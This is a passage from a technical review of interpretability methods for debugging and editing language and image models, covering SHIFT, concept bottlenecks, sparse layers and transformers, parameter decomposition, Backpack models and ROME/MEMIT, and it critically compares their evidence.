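| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
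| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of the four possible, with the lowest profession accuracy.

SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's accuracy on profession without any training examples of male nurses or female professors. In a later version of the experiment, deleting random features instead left accuracy at 61.8%, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers also tried to do the same job by reading individual neurons, which would have been native reading of a dense model, but gave up because they couldn't interpret them. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to delete, the result was far worse than SHIFT's.

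### How fair was the bottleneck baseline?

Both methods used the same frozen language model, the same training biographies and the same kind of linear layer on top, and neither used balanced labels in training. This makes the difference in their results fairly easy to interpret.

The test accuracies also show that the bottleneck still relied on gender, although none of its concepts was about gender. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c the accuracy on the other two groups. The four groups are equal in size, so profession accuracy is P = (a + c)/2 and gender accuracy is G = (a + 1 − c)/2, which gives a = P + G − ½ and c = P − G + ½. For the bottleneck, a is 93% and c is 73%, compared with 95% and 91% for retrained SHIFT. If the bottleneck's only problem had been that 20 keywords carry too little information, it should have done about equally badly on both. Its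 reliance on gender is leakage, probably because Pythia's vector for "nurse" also encodes female gender.

But the bottleneck got much less attention. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features one by one, deleted most of them and then retrained. Nobody inspected the 20 concepts, dropped the ones that tracked gender or tried a longer list. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives two reasons to retrain a bottleneck after deleting a concept. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may perform badly without it. An equally careful attempt on the bottleneck would have included deletion and retraining designed to address these problems.

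The same researchers wrote the keyword list and judged the features, and they knew that gender was the shortcut. They present SHIFT as a way to remove a cue that nobody has identified in advance. It could work that way, because someone who found dozens of features about "she" and "née" would become suspicious. Testing this would require judges who didn't know about the shortcut, as in the image study. SHIFT's judges also had a slower task than pruning a list of ten named concepts, because they had to work out what each feature meant.

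### Larger models and simpler baselines

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison on larger models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It adds sparse probing, which predicts the profession from a small number of autoencoder features, and the paper's own method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso finds the important features with a sparse linear regression instead of gradients, and a person then deletes those related to gender.

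| Profession accuracy / worst group in Yin and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited classifier | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
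| Oracle | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

On these models, deletion alone removes the dependence on gender (gender accuracy is 51.6% and 52.8%) but damages the classifier's ability to recognise professions, leaving it more than 17 points behind the bottleneck. Retraining repairs the damage, but the advantage of retrained SHIFT over the bottleneck shrinks as the model grows, from 9.8 points of profession accuracy on Pythia to 4.1 on the smaller Gemma and 1.3 on the larger one. Over the same range, its accuracy on the worst group goes from 21.3 points ahead of the bottleneck to 1.2 behind. The bottleneck's gender accuracy falls to 50% on both Gemma models, so the gender leakage that lowered its performance on Pythia has almost gone. On the larger Gemma, every method except deletion without retraining performs about as well as the oracle, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

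CircuitLasso's main advantage is that it takes less computing time. On the larger Gemma it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting 59 features for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT, which in practice would probably take longer than the computation.

A much simpler baseline needs no interpretability. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary linear classifier on the rest. With activations from an early layer of Pythia, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% for the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. Accuracy was only 86.5% with activations from the layer that SHIFT's classifier used, so the method depends on a good choice of layer. The post also reports that ten of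 SHIFT's 55 deleted features sit directly after the word embeddings, where they can represent little more than individual words. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were deleted.

This is the text version of painting the coloured squares out of the bird pictures. The engineer has to know what the shortcut is and be able to list the words that carry it. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful, but does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) supports that view of the dataset. In its experiments, each profession's vocabulary predicted the label so well that the researchers had to flip 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue.

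Later work has used SHIFT mainly to compare post hoc tools with one another. *SAEBench* (2025) automates it as a test of sparse autoencoders, adds a dataset of Amazon reviews, and scores each autoencoder by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before).

On the original Pythia figures, SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 and the concept bottleneck 0.69.

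A classifier with a single task can still work after losing everything it represents about gender, but a general language model needs some of that information to work out who "she" refers to. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) looked for this kind of damage in Gemma-2-9B. They deleted features that contributed to stereotypes linking professions with race and gender, which weakened the stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better than choosing them by their estimated effect on the output, so no single selection method was best in every case.

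## Sparse weights: from a readable final layer to whole transformers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave a trained network a readable final layer by using named concepts as that layer's inputs. Another way to make the final layer readable is to keep the network's own unnamed features and set most of the layer's weights to zero, so that each class depends on only a few features. Researchers tried this on final layers in 2021 and extended it to entire language models in 2025.

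### A final layer with few weights

The image network ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 features and a final layer that gives each of 1,000 classes a weight for every feature, about two million weights in all. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, froze the features and fitted a new final layer with the *elastic net*, which chooses the weights β that minimise

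prediction error + λ [ ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ].

The ‖β‖₁ term pushes weights to exactly zero, and the other penalty keeps them small. α sets the balance between the two, and λ sets their overall strength. The researchers fitted layers for many values of λ and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to reach 72.2% accuracy, down from 74.0%. Accuracy fell further on photographs of ten kinds of place, from 83.3% to 77.4%, but rose on recognising insults, from 72.7% to 77.1%.

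Looking instead at only the largest weights in an ordinary dense layer can be very misleading. On a sentiment task, a language model with a dense final layer was right 91.5% of the time using all its features, but 53.1% using the five with the largest weights, barely better than guessing. With a sparse final layer, five features were enough to reach the model's full accuracy of 90.4%.

The features were as opaque as before, so Wong and colleagues needed post hoc tools to show them to people. In their first test, online workers saw five features that a network used to recognise an unnamed class. For each feature, they saw its weight and a computer-generated picture that strongly activates it. They then picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one; guessing would give 33.3%.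 The features and the display were the same for both, so the final layer explains the difference. But five features were a much larger share of what the sparse layer used, which was 39 per class, than of what the dense layer used. The test also measured prediction rather than debugging.

The second test was closer to a search for shortcuts. Workers saw photographs from two classes that activated the same feature, said whether the photographs shared a pattern, and judged whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. They identified a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. However, a smaller share of those patterns belonged to the surroundings, so it's unclear whether the sparse layer helped people find more shortcuts or mostly more legitimate cues. The researchers confirmed some of the shortcuts by altering photographs. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse model's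 prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel".

In the third test, setting a single feature to zero corrected about 26% of the sparse model's mistakes. Workers who didn't know either class judged that this feature matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. People could therefore often see the cause of a mistake, but a program had already found it. This test had no dense-layer group, so it can't show that sparsity made the mistakes easier to explain.

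A fourth test involved no human judgement. A program replaced a word that activated a feature with one that had the opposite effect on that feature. The swap reversed the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

The researchers themselves did the most convincing debugging, on a toxic-comment detector that its developers had retrained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as toxic. With a sparse final layer, the words that activated its features showed that it now treated such mentions as strong evidence *against* toxicity. When the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had caught, it classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The version with the original dense layer did the same for 62.2% of those comments, although the problem was much harder to see in that layer.

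Researchers found a real fault in a dense model by reading a sparser copy of it. The size of the fault is uncertain, because they didn't report how many comments would pass if a neutral word were added, and their examples scored only just above the toxicity threshold. The 62.2% may also include comments that the dense model would have missed anyway.

### Making nearly every weight zero

A sparse final layer leaves everything before it unreadable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied sparsity to whole language models. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each position in that list is a *channel*. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens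 to later ones, and layers of neurons process each token separately. Both read from the channels and add their results back to them.

After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If the weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 and it keeps two, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The number of weights kept falls over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily use a concept spread over hundreds of channels, so training tends to put each concept in a few places.

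The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave every neuron and channel a switch. Turning a switch off freezes that part at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser searches for the switch settings that minimise

task loss + k × (number of parts left on),

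where k sets how much small size matters. The researchers took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They measured its size in *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts.

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss on its training task. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is a proxy score. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. In an undated post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, lead researcher Leo Gao calls the need to train special models a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

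### A bracket counter that takes an average

To check that small circuits were also understandable, the researchers interpreted three of them by hand, which took about a day each. They had chosen ones that looked simple. One circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. Two are needed when the list is inside another list. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates three channels that serve as bracket detectors.
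2. An attention head in layer 2 gives nearly equal attention to every token so far. It therefore writes the *average* of the detector signal into another channel, where a larger value stands for deeper nesting.
3. A head in layer 4 compares that value with a threshold. If the value is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The weakness is in the second step. If the text has k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n, but the right answer doesn't depend on n. The circuit also counts opening brackets that have nothing to do with the list. The following numbers are invented and assume a threshold of 0.08.

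| Text so far (invented) | k/n | Predicted closing brackets | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list, 20 tokens | 1/20 = 0.05 | One | Yes |
| List inside a list, 20 tokens | 2/20 = 0.10 | Two | Yes |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray opening bracket, 22 tokens | 2/22 = 0.09 | Two | No |
| List inside a list, 40 tokens | 2/40 = 0.05 | One | No |

The researchers predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a simple list twice. Long nested lists made the model close only once, an effect they call *context dilution*. This failure occurred in both the full model and the pruned circuit, and varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists.

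This is debugging in the full sense, because the researchers found both a fault and its cause. Nobody had planted the fault, unlike the coloured squares in the bird pictures, and the predictions could easily have been wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence that transparent models are *better* for debugging. The paper reports no attempt to find the fault by analysing a dense model, so post hoc tools might have revealed it too. A programmer with no access to the model's internals might also have found it by trying longer and longer lists. By reading the circuit, the researchers learned which inputs to try and why the model would fail on them, but the experiment doesn't show how much time this saved. Measuring that would take three teams: one with the sparse model, one with a dense model and post hoc tools, and one that could only run inputs.

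The failure in dense models doesn't establish that they also take an average, because a model could lose track of brackets in a long text for many reasons. The stray bracket in a comment would test averaging more specifically, but the paper reports only that context dilution carries over to dense models. Still, finding a dense model's fault by studying a sparse one is useful whether or not the cause is the same, much as it was with the toxic comments.

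The researchers didn't repair the bracket counter. To do so, they would have to replace the average with something closer to a count, then test the change on short lists, long lists and ordinary code.

### Bridges to a dense model

The sparse bracket counter and the dense models were separate networks, so a part of one had no known counterpart in the other. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model to match a particular dense model layer by layer. They placed a *bridge* between each pair of corresponding layers, with an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back.

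Training penalises errors in both conversions. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's. This encourages the sparse model to carry out similar steps to the dense model in the same order, as well as produce the same answers.

The bridge can then transfer an intervention. Suppose a channel in the sparse model has the value a for the current text and would have the value a′ if one property of the text were different. The change to the dense model's activations is

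Δh = s (a′ − a) d,

where d is the direction that the bridge assigns to that channel and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

The researchers tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, the text had a double quotation mark, and they set a channel that distinguishes single from double marks to its value for a single one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they used a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "if" or "while", after which Python requires a colon. The text ended with "return True", which needs no colon, but changing the channel made the dense model more likely to write one. This effect was weaker than in the first task.

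Both changes are interventions on single inputs, so they show that the channels have roughly the expected meaning in the dense model, but not that this method can make lasting edits. Other ways to find a direction to change take less compute. Laguna and colleagues, for example, used a probe to intervene on concepts in a dense network. Training a second model would be justified only if a bridge gave more precise control than a direction taken from the dense model's own activations.

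### Does a small circuit describe the model?

Someone who debugs a model by reading a circuit needs that circuit to be the one the model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

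Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue a prompt such as "when Rita went to the shop," with "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 parts. Switching off thousands of parts changes a model so much that the search can build a new mechanism from those that remain.

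Another test shows how this could mislead a debugger. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. A circuit can find the right pronoun by checking Leo's gender, or by checking Mia's and choosing the opposite. Drori pruned on prompts where the two names differed in gender, so both rules worked. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must mainly have used the first rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. Someone relying on one of those circuits would have reported a serious fault that the model didn't have.

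Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The criticism also applies less directly to the original paper, because Drori usually set deleted parts to zero instead of to their average. This gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The bracket circuit correctly predicted what the full model would do on new inputs, which is stronger evidence for it than its size.

Comparisons between sparse and dense models also depend on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and 75%-sparse versions of a transformer on simple logical proofs. The lists of each model's ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule chose which ones made the list. When the ties were broken at random, the overlap fell sharply. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads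 showed little overlap from the start, sometimes close to the level expected by chance. The way ties are broken can therefore determine whether two models appear to share a mechanism, which would help explain why a fault carries over from one to the other.

Pruning an existing model would take much less compute, but it doesn't seem to give the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image transformer, then retrained it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that reproduced the model's decisions about that class, and compared circuits that were equally faithful to their own models. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its parts on average, and the pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. The same retraining without pruning also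 made the circuits slightly larger, but pruning added more.

The pruned circuits did contain about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. They were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights. This could also explain part of the 16-fold difference at OpenAI, which is also a count of weights. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted parts instead of weights and still found smaller circuits on most tasks. Training with sparse weights from the start may explain why Zhang's result differs from the others, but Zhang's models also worked with images instead of text.

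In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with individual neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Better ways of tracing circuits in dense models could therefore narrow the gap with sparse models.

### How many weights have a readable role?

Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers think of testing. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled individual nonzero weights to find out when each one matters. They set each weight to zero and collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

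To score a rule, the program removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule held. *Recovery* is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule holds − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss).

A second number, *inverse*, is calculated the same way, but with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* hold. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it only where the rule holds reduces that rise to 1, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule does not hold reduces the rise to 8, so inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that holds for more than half of all tokens fails automatically, because a rule that always holds would get a perfect score without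 explaining anything.

The stricter test used ten more text samples, none of them used to write or choose the rule. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its average score on these samples passed and was clearly distinguishable from noise.

| Share of sampled weights in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
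| Drori's sparse model (short stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (short stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, which is a good reason to distrust explanations tested only on the examples used to produce them. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training data, while OpenAI's model and Pythia differ in both.

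About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero and need no explanation. Only about 1.8 of every 100 weights are nonzero and lack a robust rule, compared with 98.5 in the dense model. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no rule that passes, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test whether anyone could use the rules to find a fault or make an edit, so these rates are proxy scores too. A single weight may also be the wrong unit for a dense model, where many weights tend to act together.

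### Taking a dense model's weights apart

The post hoc alternative is to find better units inside weights that already exist. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a dense language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, in the incoming activations and writes in one direction, u_c. Training looks for pieces such that, on any given input, all but a few can be removed with little harm. An adversary chooses how much of each of the others to remove, so that pieces can't appear removable just because their effects happen to cancel out. This addresses the problem Drori found with pruning.

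One of their examples is another bracket task, in which the model has to close an angle bracket. When the adversary could choose which unimportant pieces to remove, the circuit needed 158 of the roughly 10,000 pieces active in the whole model. With a simpler method that always removes every unimportant piece, 14 seemed to be enough, but that small circuit failed completely against the adversary. These numbers aren't comparable with the circuit sizes in the sparse transformers, because the unit, task and test all differ. The example does show that even a simple behaviour can be spread widely through a dense model, and that a lenient test can badly underestimate how widely.

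Unlike the sparse-transformer studies, Bushnaq and colleagues also made a lasting edit. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, which means writing "o" after a colon or a similar character. The edit had to leave other uses of the colon alone, so it wasn't enough to change how the model treats that character. They found six pieces in layer 2 that responded mainly to the first character of an emoticon. They chose one and replaced what it writes:

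W′ = W − (u + αô) vᵀ.

Here ô is the direction that represents "o" in the model's output layer, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit removes the old piece, uvᵀ, and replaces it with −αôvᵀ. The piece's reading vᵀx is negative on emoticons, so the two minus signs cancel. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edit adds 6 units in the direction of "o". When the reading is close to zero, the edit does almost nothing.

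The control was fine-tuning the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix without requiring any understanding of it. Training used either 10 or 947 examples. It rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalized changes to predictions on the surrounding tokens. The evaluation compared the probability of "o" with two side effects: changes in predictions within 20 tokens of an emoticon, and changes across the rest of the dataset.

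With 947 examples, fine-tuning did less damage than the hand edit, both near emoticons and across the rest of the dataset. With 10 examples, it still did less damage near emoticons but did not beat the hand edit on the rest of the dataset. Understanding the weights therefore helped most when training examples were scarce, plausibly because a handful of examples gives fine-tuning little information about which behavior to preserve.

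This editing test is better than most because it measures damage as well as success and includes LoRA, a strong method that needs no interpretability. It has two weaknesses. The researchers used the chosen piece to find LoRA's training examples, so LoRA benefited from the decomposition too. They also measured success only where that piece was active, which favours the hand edit. The other five pieces also respond to emoticons, so the hand edit may miss emoticons that the test never counted.

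They chose a behaviour that a few pieces seemed to control, and they call the result preliminary. The edit was also the first one they tried, and a better choice of direction might do less damage in the next layer. Even so, the dense model now has a lasting edit with measured side effects, while the sparse transformers have only Gao and colleagues' temporary changes through bridges. The sparse models have the better debugging result, because reading the bracket circuit revealed a fault that nobody had planted.

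## The Backpack language model against fine-tuning and MEMIT

Bushnaq and colleagues had to split a dense model's weights into parts before they could edit one by hand. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) instead built a language model with parts intended for editing. A 2024 follow-up compared ways of editing this model and tested MEMIT, a leading editing method for dense models, under the same rules.

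### Sixteen vectors for every word

An ordinary transformer represents the word "science" differently in every sentence, so it's hard to change what the model associates with the word everywhere at once. A Backpack stores 16 *sense vectors* for each word (strictly, each token), and these don't depend on the context. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight:

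o = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α_jℓ C(xⱼ)_ℓ.

Here C(xⱼ)_ℓ is sense vector ℓ of the j-th word, and α_jℓ is its nonnegative weight. A matrix E turns o into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Multiplying a single sense vector by E gives its contribution to the score of each possible next word. Context changes only the weight on this contribution. One sense vector of "science" favours "fiction", another favours "replication" and a third favours "settled". These roles emerged in training without anyone assigning them.

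In this respect a Backpack resembles an additive model, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights α from the whole text. So a reader can see what each word can contribute, but not why the network gave it a large weight in a particular sentence. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and write that they consider no architecture inherently interpretable.

The largest Backpack tested has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters. It did better on a test of long-range context but worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). So the capability gap is small at this size, but the Backpack needs more parameters and takes longer to train.

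The researchers also edited sense vectors by hand. When they replaced the "Apple" component of the sense vectors of "MacBook" with "HP", the model wrote about HP's laptops. Sense 10 of many job titles favoured the stereotypical pronoun. In simple prompts such as "My CEO said that", the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.3 times as probable as the other, and setting sense 10 to zero reduced this ratio to 2.9. In the ordinary transformer, removing a "he minus she" direction from the job title's embedding only reduced the ratio from 7.0 to 6.7. This is a weak control because it changes only the transformer's input, and the later layers probably add more stereotypes.

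### How ROME and MEMIT edit a dense model

The standard way to edit a fact in a dense model is *locate-and-edit*: find the weights that hold the fact and rewrite them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, the best-known early example, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found the weights by *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

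1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record all the activations.
2. The second adds noise to the words "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one recorded activation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers contributed much more to this recovery than the attention heads.

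ROME therefore treats a weight matrix W in one of these MLP layers as a lookup table. The input k, called the *key*, represents the subject, and the output Wk, called the *value*, represents the information the model retrieves about it. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing other outputs as little as possible.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), stores thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8:

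1. For each fact, it takes the activation h at the last token of the subject's name in layer 8. Gradient descent then finds a replacement z that makes the new answer likely after various random opening texts.
2. It starts at layer 3, where it collects the facts' keys as the columns of a matrix K. A second matrix, R, holds the changes it wants in the layer's output. Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the difference between z and h, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on.
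3. It adds Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹ to the layer's weights, recomputes the activations and moves up a layer.

C summarises the keys that the layer receives in ordinary text, a proxy for the model's existing knowledge. The formula gives the least-squares compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME has the same objective but requires the new fact to fit exactly.

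In a simplified case with one new fact, suppose its key has length 1 and C is 0.25 times the identity matrix. The layer then makes 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of MEMIT's target change. A different subject whose key has an overlap (dot product) of 0.1 with the first unintentionally gets 8% of the target change. Unintended changes therefore tend to affect similar subjects.

In the original test, MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch. The model was then tested only on short questions. It correctly answered 96.7% of the questions about these facts and 89.7% of rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

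### One example per behaviour and a cap on the damage

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a harder test in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. The editing method learns each behaviour from one simple example, and the edited model is then tested on different, usually more complex text. In the capitals task, the training sentences average about 10 tokens and the test passages about 110.

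| Task in the 2024 test | Training example | Success on the test text |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | The capital of Nauru is Yaren | At least 20% probability for the capital |
| Chief executives | The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo | At least 5% for the name |
| Stereotypes | A sentence calling researchers coldhearted, to unlearn | Less than 0.1% for the stereotype |
| Pronouns | "The nurse said", followed by "she" or "he" | Neither more than 1.5 times as likely as the other |
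| Rare verbs | "The pilots screen", not "screens" | Correct form at least 16 times as likely |
| New people and things | A paragraph about someone newly famous | At least 5% for a related name |

To limit general damage, every editing method is also held to the same three caps on how much the model's loss on general web text may rise: 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The Backpack's loss is about 3.0, so the strictest cap allows a rise of only about 0.00003.

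However, an average over web text barely changes when an edit damages only a few rare topics. The researchers therefore added *hard negatives*, passages in which a careless edit would do harm. After learning that Tokyo is Japan's capital, for example, the model should still predict "Kyoto" in a sentence about that city's temples.

### Teaching the Backpack that Nauru's capital is Yaren

The 2024 paper introduced *sense fine-tuning*, which edits a few sense vectors and freezes the rest of the model. The Backpack splits "Nauru" into several tokens, one of which is "aur". Each token has 16 sense vectors, which makes about 800,000 in the whole vocabulary. To choose among them, the program scores each sense vector c by

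importance(c) = (weight of c when predicting the answer) − λ × (average weight of c in ordinary text).

With λ set to 1,000, the second term rules out vectors used often in ordinary text, such as those of "the". The program keeps roughly the ten highest-scoring vectors for each example, which here include some of the vectors of "aur".

It then trains these vectors by gradient descent. Leaving aside a penalty for changing predictions on ordinary text, each step is

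c ← c + η α (E_y − Ē),

where η is the step size, α is the weight of c, E_y is the embedding of the correct next token and Ē is the average embedding of the tokens the model currently expects. The vector moves towards "Y" and "aren", the two tokens of "Yaren", and away from whatever the model would have written instead.

Suppose training raises one vector's score for "Yaren" by 4 (an invented figure, treating the name as one token). In a passage about Nauru's government, the network gives the vector a weight of 0.5, which adds 2 to the total score for "Yaren" and would raise its probability from 4% to 24%, enough to pass the test. In a passage about Nauru's phosphate mines, the weight might be 0.05, and the probability would rise only from 4% to 5%. The edit works well only if the frozen transformer already gives the vector a large weight where a capital is called for and a small weight elsewhere.

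Predictions stay exactly the same for any text that contains none of the edited tokens, much as editing the asthma term could only affect asthma patients. But "aur" can also be part of other words, and the edit may make "Yaren" more likely after those too.

### Results on the Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues compared sense fine-tuning with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and with LoRA. They used the same 170-million-parameter Backpack, examples and caps for all three. Before editing, the Backpack succeeded on 29.6% of the tests, averaged over the six tasks.

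| Rise in loss allowed | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gain in success, in points* | | | |
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| *Change in loss on hard negatives (lower is better)* | | | |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Sense fine-tuning had the largest average gain at every cap, and its lead over the other methods was proportionally greatest at the strict caps. At the loosest cap, it also did the most damage on hard negatives, where the average loss had started at 24.8. Most of that damage was in the stereotype and rare-verb tasks. The method's best result was at the strictest cap, where the damage disappeared and most of the gain remained.

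The gains varied widely by task. At the strictest cap, sense fine-tuning raised success by 12.0 points for pronouns and 10.6 for rare verbs, but by only 2.6 for capitals, 1.9 for stereotypes, 1.6 for chief executives and 0.2 for new people and things. It had no clear lead on capitals, where full fine-tuning gained 2.0 points. Sense fine-tuning is much better suited to changing which of two words the model prefers than to adding facts.

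Because all three methods edited the same model, the comparison can't show that Backpacks are easier to edit than dense models. It is also weak evidence about the value of readability, since a program chose the vectors without anyone needing to read them. A useful control would fine-tune only the input embeddings of the same tokens in a dense transformer. Like the Backpack edit, this would leave the model's predictions unchanged on text without those tokens, so it would show how much of the benefit comes from having separate senses.

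### MEMIT under the same rules

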